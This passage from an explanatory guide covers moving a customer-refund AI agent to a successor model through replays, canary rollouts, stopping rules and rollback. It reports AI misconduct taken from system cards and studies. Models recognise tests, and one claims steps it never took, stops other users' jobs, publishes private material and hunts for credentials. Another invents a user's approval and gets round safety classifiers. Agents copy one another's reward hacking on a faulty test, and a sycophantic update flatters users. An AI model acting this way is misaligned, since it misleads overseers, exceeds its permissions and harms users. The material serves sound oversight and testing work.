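Each of the four aids helped on its own, and with all four the imitation fooled the judge 49.5% of the time. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the misbehaviour rates roughly matched the real ones, allowing for the margin of error. When they replayed the sessions with GPT-5.5, the new model misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

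This is the closest evidence to the retailer's problem, and it supports simulating an agent's tools before a switch. It is weaker than the evidence on chat because the results do not compare the GPT-5.5 forecast with the model's later behavior. The sessions also came from a subset for which OpenAI had the complete code, and few operators keep such full records. A simulated result can be wrong even when a judge rates it as convincing. The original session is least helpful when the new model does something very different, which is when the team most needs to know what would have happened.

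The refund agent's tools are simpler than a programmer's. Ordinary software can look up an order in a copy of the database, and a fake payment service can check the amount, return a payment number and record the request without moving any money. This software gives the same answer every time, so it is better than a model wherever it can do the job. The retailer needs a model mainly to play the customer, and the team should be most sceptical of results that depend on what the simulated customer said.

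### Do models recognise copied traffic?

Replayed conversations should give a model fewer signs that it is being tested than invented ones do. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify finished transcripts as real use or tests. They also searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being watched or graded, and for statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested.

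| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model reasoned about being watched or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| Model reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |

Much of the difference came from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The 5% of real conversations that the model classified as tests mostly involved people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

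An agent's replayed work may be easier to recognise. The Mythos Preview system card reports that outside testers reproduced real tasks in their own testing software and asked Claude models to pick out the genuine records. Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time, Opus 4.6 76% and Sonnet 4.6 66%. When the testers didn't ask, Mythos Preview mentioned in 12% of runs that it might be in a test, and Opus 4.6 never did. A low rate of such remarks is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

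The retailer can remove many of the clues by running the replay through the production harness, with the same tool names, prompts and error messages.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Replay was part of a safety check that Anthropic introduced in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had let employees use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models that Anthropic first kept it out of internal agent tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it.

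During that time, staff from several teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real prompts from Anthropic's own coding agents while automated monitors examined the results. They also ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour, including a version in which they suppressed internal signs that the model recognised a test. Other checks examined whether the model could evade safeguards and whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. Security specialists tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block, and employees began using the model on 24 February.

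The review found no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own, and the model refused to steal the weights or keys. But the review also found that the model sometimes misrepresented its work, for instance by claiming to have carried out steps it hadn't.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when employees were using early versions under monitoring. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user, despite warnings to be careful. It also published an employee's technical material on a public website, and searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions it later improved.

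Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed these problems. The incidents tended to happen in long sessions, which its automated audit could not imitate convincingly. They were also rare. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The test was restricted to a few people, which limited the variety of tasks, and the short deadline encouraged everyone to look for the most blatant failures.

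A longer replay would not have solved all of this, because records of an older model's work cannot contain tasks that nobody would have given it. Once employees trusted Mythos Preview, they gave it broader access than earlier models and supervised it less. If the retailer plans to raise the refund limit from $200 to $500 because the successor is more capable, its old records will contain no unsupervised payments above $200. The retailer should switch models under the old limit first and decide later whether to raise it.

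Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, describes monitoring during early internal use but has no section on such a review, though Anthropic may have carried one out without reporting it. The monitoring again found rare but serious behaviour. In one case, Mythos 5 invented a user message approving a change to an experiment, then made the change. Anthropic also reports that monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised.

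An agent that invents an approval for an experiment could also invent one for a refund, which is another reason for the payment gateway to check approvals in the ledger. Anthropic's experience also suggests that a replay that goes well should not shorten the period of close monitoring after a switch. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview, so even a well-funded team cannot assume its checks worked as planned.

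### What an operator can copy

A useful replay requires complete records, though not OpenAI's volume of data. A chat transcript leaves out most of what the model saw, so for each step the harness should save the system prompt, the list of tools, the retrieved memories, every tool result and the date. If the retailer waits for a retirement notice to start saving these, it may have only a few weeks of material. The records still won't include hidden reasoning that the successor cannot read, so for a fair comparison the incumbent should also replay the cases without it.

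The way the team samples cases affects the result. OpenAI chose messages at random, which gives long conversations more weight because they contain more messages. The retailer wants to know how many tasks go wrong, so it should choose tasks at random and then a point within each. It can also replay extra cases from risky groups, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 1% of customers put pressure on the agent, and the successor makes unauthorised refunds in 4% of those cases and in no others. The overall rate is

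0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.04%

or four unauthorised refunds a day in 10,000 tasks, twice the incumbent's number. Without the correction, a sample in which half the customers applied pressure would suggest a rate of 2%, or 200 a day.

The incumbent's recorded action is only a point of comparison, because the incumbent may have been wrong. A program can set aside the cases where both models did the same thing and check the payments in the remaining cases against the policy. Employees can then judge the cases the program can't settle, without knowing which model took which action. They should also read a sample of the cases where the models agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

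In both replay and shadow deployment, the successor should have its own login, without the right to pay refunds, send messages or change records. The team should block its access to the rest of the network and confirm the block by trying to get past it. A harness setting that disables payments is a weaker protection, because one configuration error could let a test issue thousands of real refunds.

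Customers wrote to the retailer for help, and some of their messages contain addresses, card details or medical reasons for a return. OpenAI used conversations only from people who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models, automatically removed identifying details first, and published only totals. The retailer should check that its privacy terms allow testing, especially if the successor comes from a provider that has never handled its customers' data. It can replace names and addresses with invented ones, but it has to use the same replacements in the messages and the order database. If a customer is "Anna Berg" in the message but still has their real name in the database, the successor will rightly refuse to confirm the customer's identity.

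A new operator may have no records of past traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could replace private ones. They used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had OpenAI's models answer the last message in each conversation and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, which is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

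The public data worked much less well for agents. In the six categories closest to agents' work, including misreported tool results and false claims of finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and some consisted only of a greeting. A retailer without an agent's records would probably learn more from a few hundred old emails between customers and employees, together with a copy of the order database.

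Whatever data it uses, the team should write down its forecasts, including the expected number of refunds, refusals and cases passed to employees, before the successor handles any real work. It can then count these outcomes the same way during the gradual rollout. If the replay led the team to expect 15% of cases to go to employees and the real figure is 25%, it should pause and find the cause, even if 25% is acceptable, because the replay's other forecasts may be wrong too.

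## How should live work be moved to the successor?

After tests and replays, the retailer still doesn't know how real customers will respond to the successor. In a canary deployment, the team gives the successor a small share of real work, compares it with the incumbent over the same days, and increases the share only if preset conditions hold. Unlike in a shadow deployment, the successor's messages reach customers and its payments go through, so its mistakes do real harm, though the small share limits how much.

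Software companies have used canaries for years. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. However, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that most research on canaries concerns ordinary software, judged on engagement or system measures, and that there has been little formal study of whether it applies to new models in changing conditions.

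### Assigning customers instead of requests

AWS recommends weighted routing for agent canaries, where a router sends a set share of traffic to each version. If the retailer's router picked a model separately for every call and sent 5% of calls to the successor, about 40% of ten-call tasks would involve both models, by the same calculation as for failover. Almost no tasks would run entirely on the successor, so the canary would rarely show what it does on its own.

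The router therefore has to assign work in units no smaller than a whole task. Google's *Canarying Releases* similarly advises that, in systems that process work in several steps, each piece of work should stay with either the canary, which runs the new version, or the control, which runs the old one.

The refund agent's work is better split by customer than by task. A customer who reports a broken lamp on Monday and asks about the money on Thursday creates two tasks, and if the router assigns them separately, the incumbent may have to keep a promise that the successor made. The harness can use a fixed formula to turn each customer's account number into a number from 0 to 99, and send customers with numbers from 0 to 4 to the successor. While the successor's share stays at 5%, each customer always gets the same model. When the share rises to 25%, customers with numbers from 5 to 24 also move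 to the successor, and nobody moves back. Cases that were already open can stay with the incumbent until they close.

Assigning customers has two drawbacks. Tasks from one customer tend to be alike, so 500 tasks from 300 customers provide less evidence than 500 tasks from 500 customers. A fraudster who finds a weakness in the successor can also exploit it on every visit, or open new accounts until one is assigned to the successor. The retailer can make this harder by assigning accounts that share an address or payment card to the same model.

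### Stages and waiting periods

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, starts new versions of its customer-support agents with 1% to 5% of traffic, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026). During this stage, the team watches customer satisfaction, errors, cases passed to employees and cases resolved without one. For an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, the bank launched each of ten variants at 1% and then increased the share.

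Two of those variants used different models. GPT-4.1 looked up the customer's data before replying without being told to, but GPT-5 did so only when the prompt told it to. One added instruction fixed this, and the GPT-5 version then did better with customers. The account is useful because it comes from a working bank. It reports satisfaction and resolution rates, but not the rate of unauthorised actions or how long each stage lasted.

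*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting a changed prompt on 5% to 10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. That is long enough to notice slow replies or failed requests, but too short for the refund agent. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one piece of work takes, and about 1% of refund tasks stay open for an average of ten days. At a 5% share, five such cases would start each day, and most would still be open when a three-day canary ended. Customers whom the successor wrongly refused may also take a week to complain.

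The retailer should compare the two models over the same days. Google warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after, because usage changes over time. If the retailer switched on a Monday, it would be comparing weekend customers with weekday ones. Google also advises running only one canary at a time, so the team should not test a new payment screen on the same customers during the comparison.

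The team also has to choose which customers to move first. LinkedIn's support system tries new ways of working in new, low-traffic workflows before extending them to established ones, according to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026). The retailer could start with a new product line. That would expose fewer customers to the successor, but they might ask easier questions than other customers, so the team would still need a random sample later.

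### Which signals should stop the rollout?

The team should write the stopping rules before the canary starts and name someone who can stop the canary at any hour. The table lists possible rules for the refund agent.

| Signal | Rule | When it becomes informative |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised tool attempts | Pause at once if the successor tries to use a login or tool it was never given; otherwise compare rates | At once, or after weeks |
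| Refusals | Stop if valid claims declined exceed the agreed margin | Days, after employees check a sample |
| Escalations (cases passed to employees) | Stop if the rate is clearly above or below the forecast | About a day |
| Cost | Stop if the cost per task, or the size of the largest refunds, rises beyond a limit | Hours to days |
| Complaints | Stop if complaints per customer clearly exceed the incumbent's | Weeks |

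*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar triggers for agents, including unusual patterns of tool calls and alerts about leaked data. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises in its agentic AI framework that high-priority alerts may justify halting an agent until a person has reviewed them. It gives attempted unauthorised access as an example of what to watch for.

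A change in the escalation rate can be detected quickly because escalations are common. If the incumbent escalates 10% of cases, the successor should escalate about 50 of its first 500, and chance would rarely move that count by more than about 13. A count of 75 would stand out on the first day. A fall matters too, since the successor may be deciding cases it should have escalated.

One signal can improve while making another worse. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction scores by sending frustrated customers and hard cases to employees. A signal may also change for reasons other than the agent's behaviour. In one of Nubank's five deployments, the share of cases resolved without an employee fell by 1.5 points because some requests to the model failed.

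Averages can hide the worst cases. At Netflix, a new version can leave the average delay before a film starts unchanged but make a few viewers wait much longer. Similarly, the refund agent's average payment could stay at $45 while a few customers receive $199 refunds they weren't owed. The retailer should therefore compare the largest refunds as well as the average.

Monitoring also has to report every measure separately for each model. In Google's example, a faulty version that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic raises the overall error rate to only 1%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. A chart of the whole refund service would hide a bad successor in the same way.

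### How much can a 5% canary detect?

At 5% of traffic, the successor handles 500 tasks a day. If it wrongly refunded one task in ten, it would make 50 unauthorised refunds a day, rather than 1,000 at full traffic. The team would also find out quickly, because the chance of 50 tasks with no such refund is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

A rarer failure is much harder to see. Suppose the successor makes three unauthorised refunds per 5,000 tasks, three times the incumbent's rate. It would then cause 0.3 a day, and over three days the chance of seeing none is

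(1 − 0.0006)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 41%

Seeing one unauthorised refund in those 1,500 tasks would not be conclusive either, because a successor exactly as good as the incumbent has a 26% chance of making at least one.

The team could tell the two rates apart by watching 13,000 tasks and raising an alarm at the sixth unauthorised refund. The alarm would go off about 5% of the time if the rate were unchanged and about 79% of the time if it had tripled. The table shows how long it would take to reach 13,000 tasks at different shares.

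| Successor's share | Unauthorised refunds a day if the rate has tripled | Chance of seeing none in three days | Days to reach 13,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 84% | 130 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 41% | 26 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.01% | 2.6 |

A small canary therefore limits the harm from a bad successor but detects rare failures poorly. The test needs 13,000 tasks whatever share of traffic the successor gets, and a successor with a tripled rate of unauthorised refunds makes about eight of them in those tasks. A small share does reduce the harm done while employees investigate. If they take two days to confirm that a refund was unauthorised, the successor makes another 0.6 on average in that time at 5% of traffic, compared with 12 at full traffic.

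The team can learn more from events that happen more often. In the earlier example, the incumbent made three blocked attempts a week to pay above its limit, and the successor made forty. With 5% of the work, the successor would make two a week. The team would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one in the first week, compared with 14% if the successor behaved like the incumbent. The team would still need to check payments, because a model can make one kind of error more often and the other less.

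### Checking every day without false alarms

During a canary, the team will want to check the results every morning and stop as soon as something seems wrong. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check raises the overall chance of a false alarm. For a measure that follows a bell curve, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once has about a 19% chance when used ten times at even intervals as the data grow.

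*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how engineers at Netflix repeatedly made this mistake. The company's canary system used tests designed for a single look, but developers ran them many times to catch faults early. Lindon and colleagues replaced them with sequential tests, which keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often anyone checks. In one case the new method took 65 seconds to detect slower starts, and in another it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped films from playing. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

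A simple sequential test for the refund agent compares two explanations of the results, that the successor's rate is 1 in 5,000 or that it is 3 in 5,000. After n tasks with k unauthorised refunds, the second explanation fits the results better than the first by a factor of about

R = 3ᵏ × e^(−0.0004n)

Each unauthorised refund triples R, and each task without one lowers it slightly. If the successor is no worse than the incumbent, the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every task and stop the rollout when R reaches 20, which happens in these cases:

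| Unauthorised refunds | Stop if they occur within about | Days at a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 750 tasks | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3,500 tasks | 7 |
| 5 | 6,200 tasks | 12.5 |
| 6 | 9,000 tasks | 18 |

The test reacts quickly if the successor is terrible, but it would take more than three weeks on average to detect a tripled rate. Lindon and colleagues likewise warn that counts take longer to judge when they arrive slowly.

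The formula also assumes that an unauthorised refund is equally likely on every day. If a fraud gang attacks the retailer in December, both models will make more unauthorised refunds, and the successor may fail the test even if it is no worse than the old model. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a sequential test that compares counts between the groups instead. If the models are equally good, about 5% of all unauthorised refunds should come from the successor's customers, whatever the season.

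### Raising permissions as well as the share

A canary can also limit what the successor may do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, recommends releasing agents in phases, gradually increasing their access and independence, and reducing both after failures. IMDA suggests limiting who can use an agent at first and which tools and systems it can reach.

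For the refund agent, the retailer could raise the successor's permissions first and its share of tasks afterwards. The last column shows the worst case, in which the successor wrongly pays the largest amount it can, once on every task.

| Stage | Share | What the successor may do without approval | Shortest wait | Worst loss in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 5% | Look up orders and answer questions | 2 days | None from payments |
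| Drafts | 5% | Write refunds for employees to approve | 7 days | None without an employee's mistake |
| Low-value actions | 5% | Pay up to $20 | 7 days | $10,000 |
| Full authority | 5% | Pay less than $200 | 7 days | $100,000 |
| Larger share | 25% | Pay less than $200 | 7 days | $500,000 |
| Complete switch | 100% | Pay less than $200 | – | $2 million |

Each step changes only one thing, so the team can tell what caused a new problem. The payment gateway should enforce the limits through the successor's own login. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) separates statistical evidence from permission limits, because good test results can't replace a limit. The framework is theoretical, and Lonkar did not test it on a working agent.

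The stages take a lot of staff time. If an employee needs three minutes per case, 500 cases a day take 25 hours, or 225 hours over the first nine days. The whole sequence takes at least 30 days, half of the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises before retiring a model. This seems reasonable for an agent that pays out money, though an agent that only summarises meetings would not justify it. A retailer short of staff could send a smaller share of cases through the first two stages.

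A more serious objection is that the successor may behave differently under supervision. The cybersecurity agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour when someone is evaluating them. A model might also take more risks with a tool called "submit for approval" than with one called "pay refund", because the first name implies that an employee will check for errors. The retailer can reduce the difference by keeping the same tool name and having the gateway hold the payment, but it can't remove the difference entirely because the delay will still be visible to the successor.

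The employees who approve drafts are unreliable too. Even at triple the error rate, only about one draft in 1,700 would become an unauthorised refund, so an employee could easily start approving drafts without reading them. IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short and regularly auditing the people who approve them. The team can plant some wrong drafts and count how many of them employees catch. It should also record how often employees change a draft, because the final payments reflect the work of both the model and the employee.

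Clean results on $20 refunds are also weak evidence of how the successor will handle $199 ones, because someone planning a fraud has little reason to try it for $15. The team should therefore treat each new permission as a new canary and restart its count of clean results. The limits still help when supervised behaviour is misleading, because they cap the loss however the successor behaves.

Following some official advice would mean stopping the refund agent well before the last stage. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. A retailer that lets its agent pay refunds without approval has chosen to accept more risk than this advice recommends, and should decide again whether to accept it for the successor.

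### When the canary affects the incumbent

A canary comparison is reliable only if the successor affects no customers but its own. Google warns that the two versions often share databases and other systems, so a bad canary can harm the control. Both may then get worse while the difference between them stays small. Google therefore advises checking each version against a fixed standard as well as against the other.

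Both models pass cases to the same employees. The incumbent normally sends them 1,000 cases a day. If the successor passed on 60% of its 500 cases instead of 10%, the employees would receive 1,250 a day. The incumbent's customers would then wait longer and complain more, which would make the successor look better by comparison than it is.

If the two models share memory, a mistaken lesson saved by the successor can affect the incumbent, even after the successor is removed. For example, the successor might save a general lesson that customers who mention a manager don't need an identity check. The incumbent may read it and follow it, and unauthorised refunds would then rise in both groups.

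Agents that work in teams can also copy each other directly. In a Google DeepMind study quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that such cheating can pass between models. Agents built on small open-weight models caused stronger closed models to cheat. The cheating could also bias the system towards giving more tasks to the cheating agents. If the retailer's software sent more cases to whichever agent closed them fastest, a successor that closed cases without resolving them could increase its own share of cases during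 the canary.

### How cheating spread among 20,000 agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on this problem. There were 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent as new in each round of work. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

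Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

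Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect depended on the model:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

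Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped later agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

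The habit could also carry over to new work. When a second problem with an empty record followed in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, at 39% compared with 32%.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the previous work of six neighbours, with no labels showing what the system had accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated,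 compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The experiments with a planted record are stronger evidence of copying than the comparison between 44% and 2%, because only the record changed and the agents who saw the cheat were chosen at random. In the comparison, Vaid chose where to put the first cheater, but later cheating arose within the network, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on than others.

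### Moving whole groups together

If the retailer's agents work in teams, these results give it a reason not to scatter successors among incumbents. Suppose each agent sees the work of m others, and the team replaces a share s of all agents at random. The chance that an incumbent sees the work of at least one successor is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

A 5% canary (s = 5%) could influence 26% of the agents that the retailer is using for comparison when each agent has six neighbours, and 54% in teams of 16. The figure falls to zero if the retailer moves whole teams and keeps their records separate.

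Moving whole teams at once also gives a better preview of the complete switch, when successors will work with each other. They may encourage or correct each other in ways that a single successor among incumbents would not show. Vaid's results suggest testing successors together before the canary as well, since a model that behaves well alone may behave badly once it can see its teammates' work.

Separation has to cover everything through which one agent can influence another. The successor's team should read a copy of the shared lessons and save new ones in its own store, which employees check before merging it with the main one. The team also needs its own task queue and, where possible, its own employees for escalated cases. If the refund agent has no teammates, assigning customers already provides most of this separation, because each customer's memory moves with the customer. The retailer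 then mainly needs to separate the general lessons.

The price is weaker evidence. Tasks handled by one team resemble each other, because the agents share memory and perhaps a type of customer. If tasks within a team have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), n tasks from one team are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at only 0.01, a day's 500 tasks would be worth about 83. Several small teams would therefore make a better canary than one large team, and the retailer should compare them with incumbent teams that do similar work.

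The case for isolation still rests on inference. Vaid did not put an old and a new version of a model in the same live team, or test whether separating groups stops the spread. All of Vaid's networks used GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Hu and colleagues mixed models, but they had trained some agents in a way that encouraged cheating. Nobody knows how often a successor in a refund team would start such a chain. Still, setting up separate memory and queues takes little work compared with cleaning up afterwards, so the retailer has good reason to use them.

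## When should an operator go back, and what can be undone?

Suppose the successor has passed its canary and handled all the retailer's refunds for ten days when an employee discovers that it accepts forged manager approvals. It has made ten unauthorised refunds a day instead of two. The team can put the incumbent's name back into the configuration within minutes, and new tasks will then go to the incumbent. But customers still have the money from 100 unauthorised refunds, and the agent still has the memories the successor wrote over those ten days.

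A full rollback has to deal with four things, and changing the name restores only the model.

| What changed | How to restore it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Put back the old snapshot's name | The provider may have retired it |
| Harness and prompts | Redeploy the saved earlier version | It may contain an outdated returns policy |
| Stored state | Remove or correct what the successor wrote | An old copy lacks everything true that the agent has learned since |
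| Outside world | Take new actions that offset the old ones | Some actions have no opposite |

In the notation used earlier, the migration turned (M, Σ, P) into (M′, Σ′, P′), because the team rewrote the prompts and the successor added memories. Changing only the model name back gives (M, Σ′, P′), an agent that nobody has tested. The formula also leaves out the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's state into what it knows and what it has changed in the world, and argues that whether those changes can be undone depends on the kind of action.

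Agent software often has an undo function, but it usually reverses only some of an agent's changes. *Rewind sessions for agents*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, explains that rewinding restores one session's own data but leaves external systems and data shared between sessions or users unchanged. If the successor had saved a false lesson in a shared store, rewinding the session would not remove it.

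Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a function in the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The function restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files it changed through shell commands. It also doesn't rewind the conversation, so the agent's context may still describe edits that no longer exist. The coding tool Kiro avoids this mismatch by rewinding the files and the conversation together.

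### Three faults in Claude Code

If a team wrongly blames a new model for a fault, the fault may remain after they go back to the old one. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the models. The model weights were not at fault, and the API worked normally. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, so agents that other companies had built with it could have got worse without a change of model.

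| Change | In place | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept erasing earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so it reversed the change.

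The bug came from a change meant to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn. The model therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool calls. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster, because the service could no longer reuse stored parts of the conversation.

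The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, it added an instruction to the prompt to write briefly. The instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A user who blamed the new model and went back to Opus 4.6 would therefore still have been affected by the instruction.

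The lower default and the bug overlapped for 12 days, and each affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish from the usual variation in complaints. When it restored the default on 7 April, the bug remained active for three more days. Someone who still saw forgetfulness in their sessions could easily have concluded that the default had nothing to do with the problem.

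Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, and to test every change to the system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations. It will limit instructions meant for one model to that model, and add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the agent less capable. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the related code, because Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had that access, while Opus 4.6 did not.

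The retailer can look for the cause in a similar way, by running both models with both sets of prompts on the cases that went wrong, in a test copy of its system. If the new model accepts forged approvals with both sets of prompts and the old model accepts them with neither, the new model is probably responsible. If both models fail only with the new prompts, the team should restore the old prompts and has no reason to go back to the old model.

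### OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, the fault did lie in the model. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

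Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to its standard evaluations, which looked good, and to the small group of users who tried the update and liked it, so it released the update. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and the user trial was very unlikely to reveal it, because people tend to like a model that flatters them.

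The same thing could happen to the retailer. A customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to complain, so a successor that pays too readily may raise satisfaction scores. If an employee finds unauthorised payments, good scores are not a reason to dismiss the finding.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm until it could complete a full reversal. On Monday it started returning all traffic to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Neither step could undo anything people had done on the model's advice.

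OpenAI has since made behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, a reason to block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the trial results look good.

### Undoing what the agent did

Database software can cancel a group of changes if one fails. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to agents. A task takes effect only if it meets its conditions; otherwise, the system reverses its intermediate effects or compensates for them. Compensation means taking a new action to offset an old one, such as cancelling a flight after booking it. This may not fully restore the starting point, since the traveller may still lose a fee.

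*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records every tool call and pairs it with a compensating call that offsets its effects. If an action fails, the system tries it again, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the compensating calls in reverse order, because later actions may depend on earlier ones.

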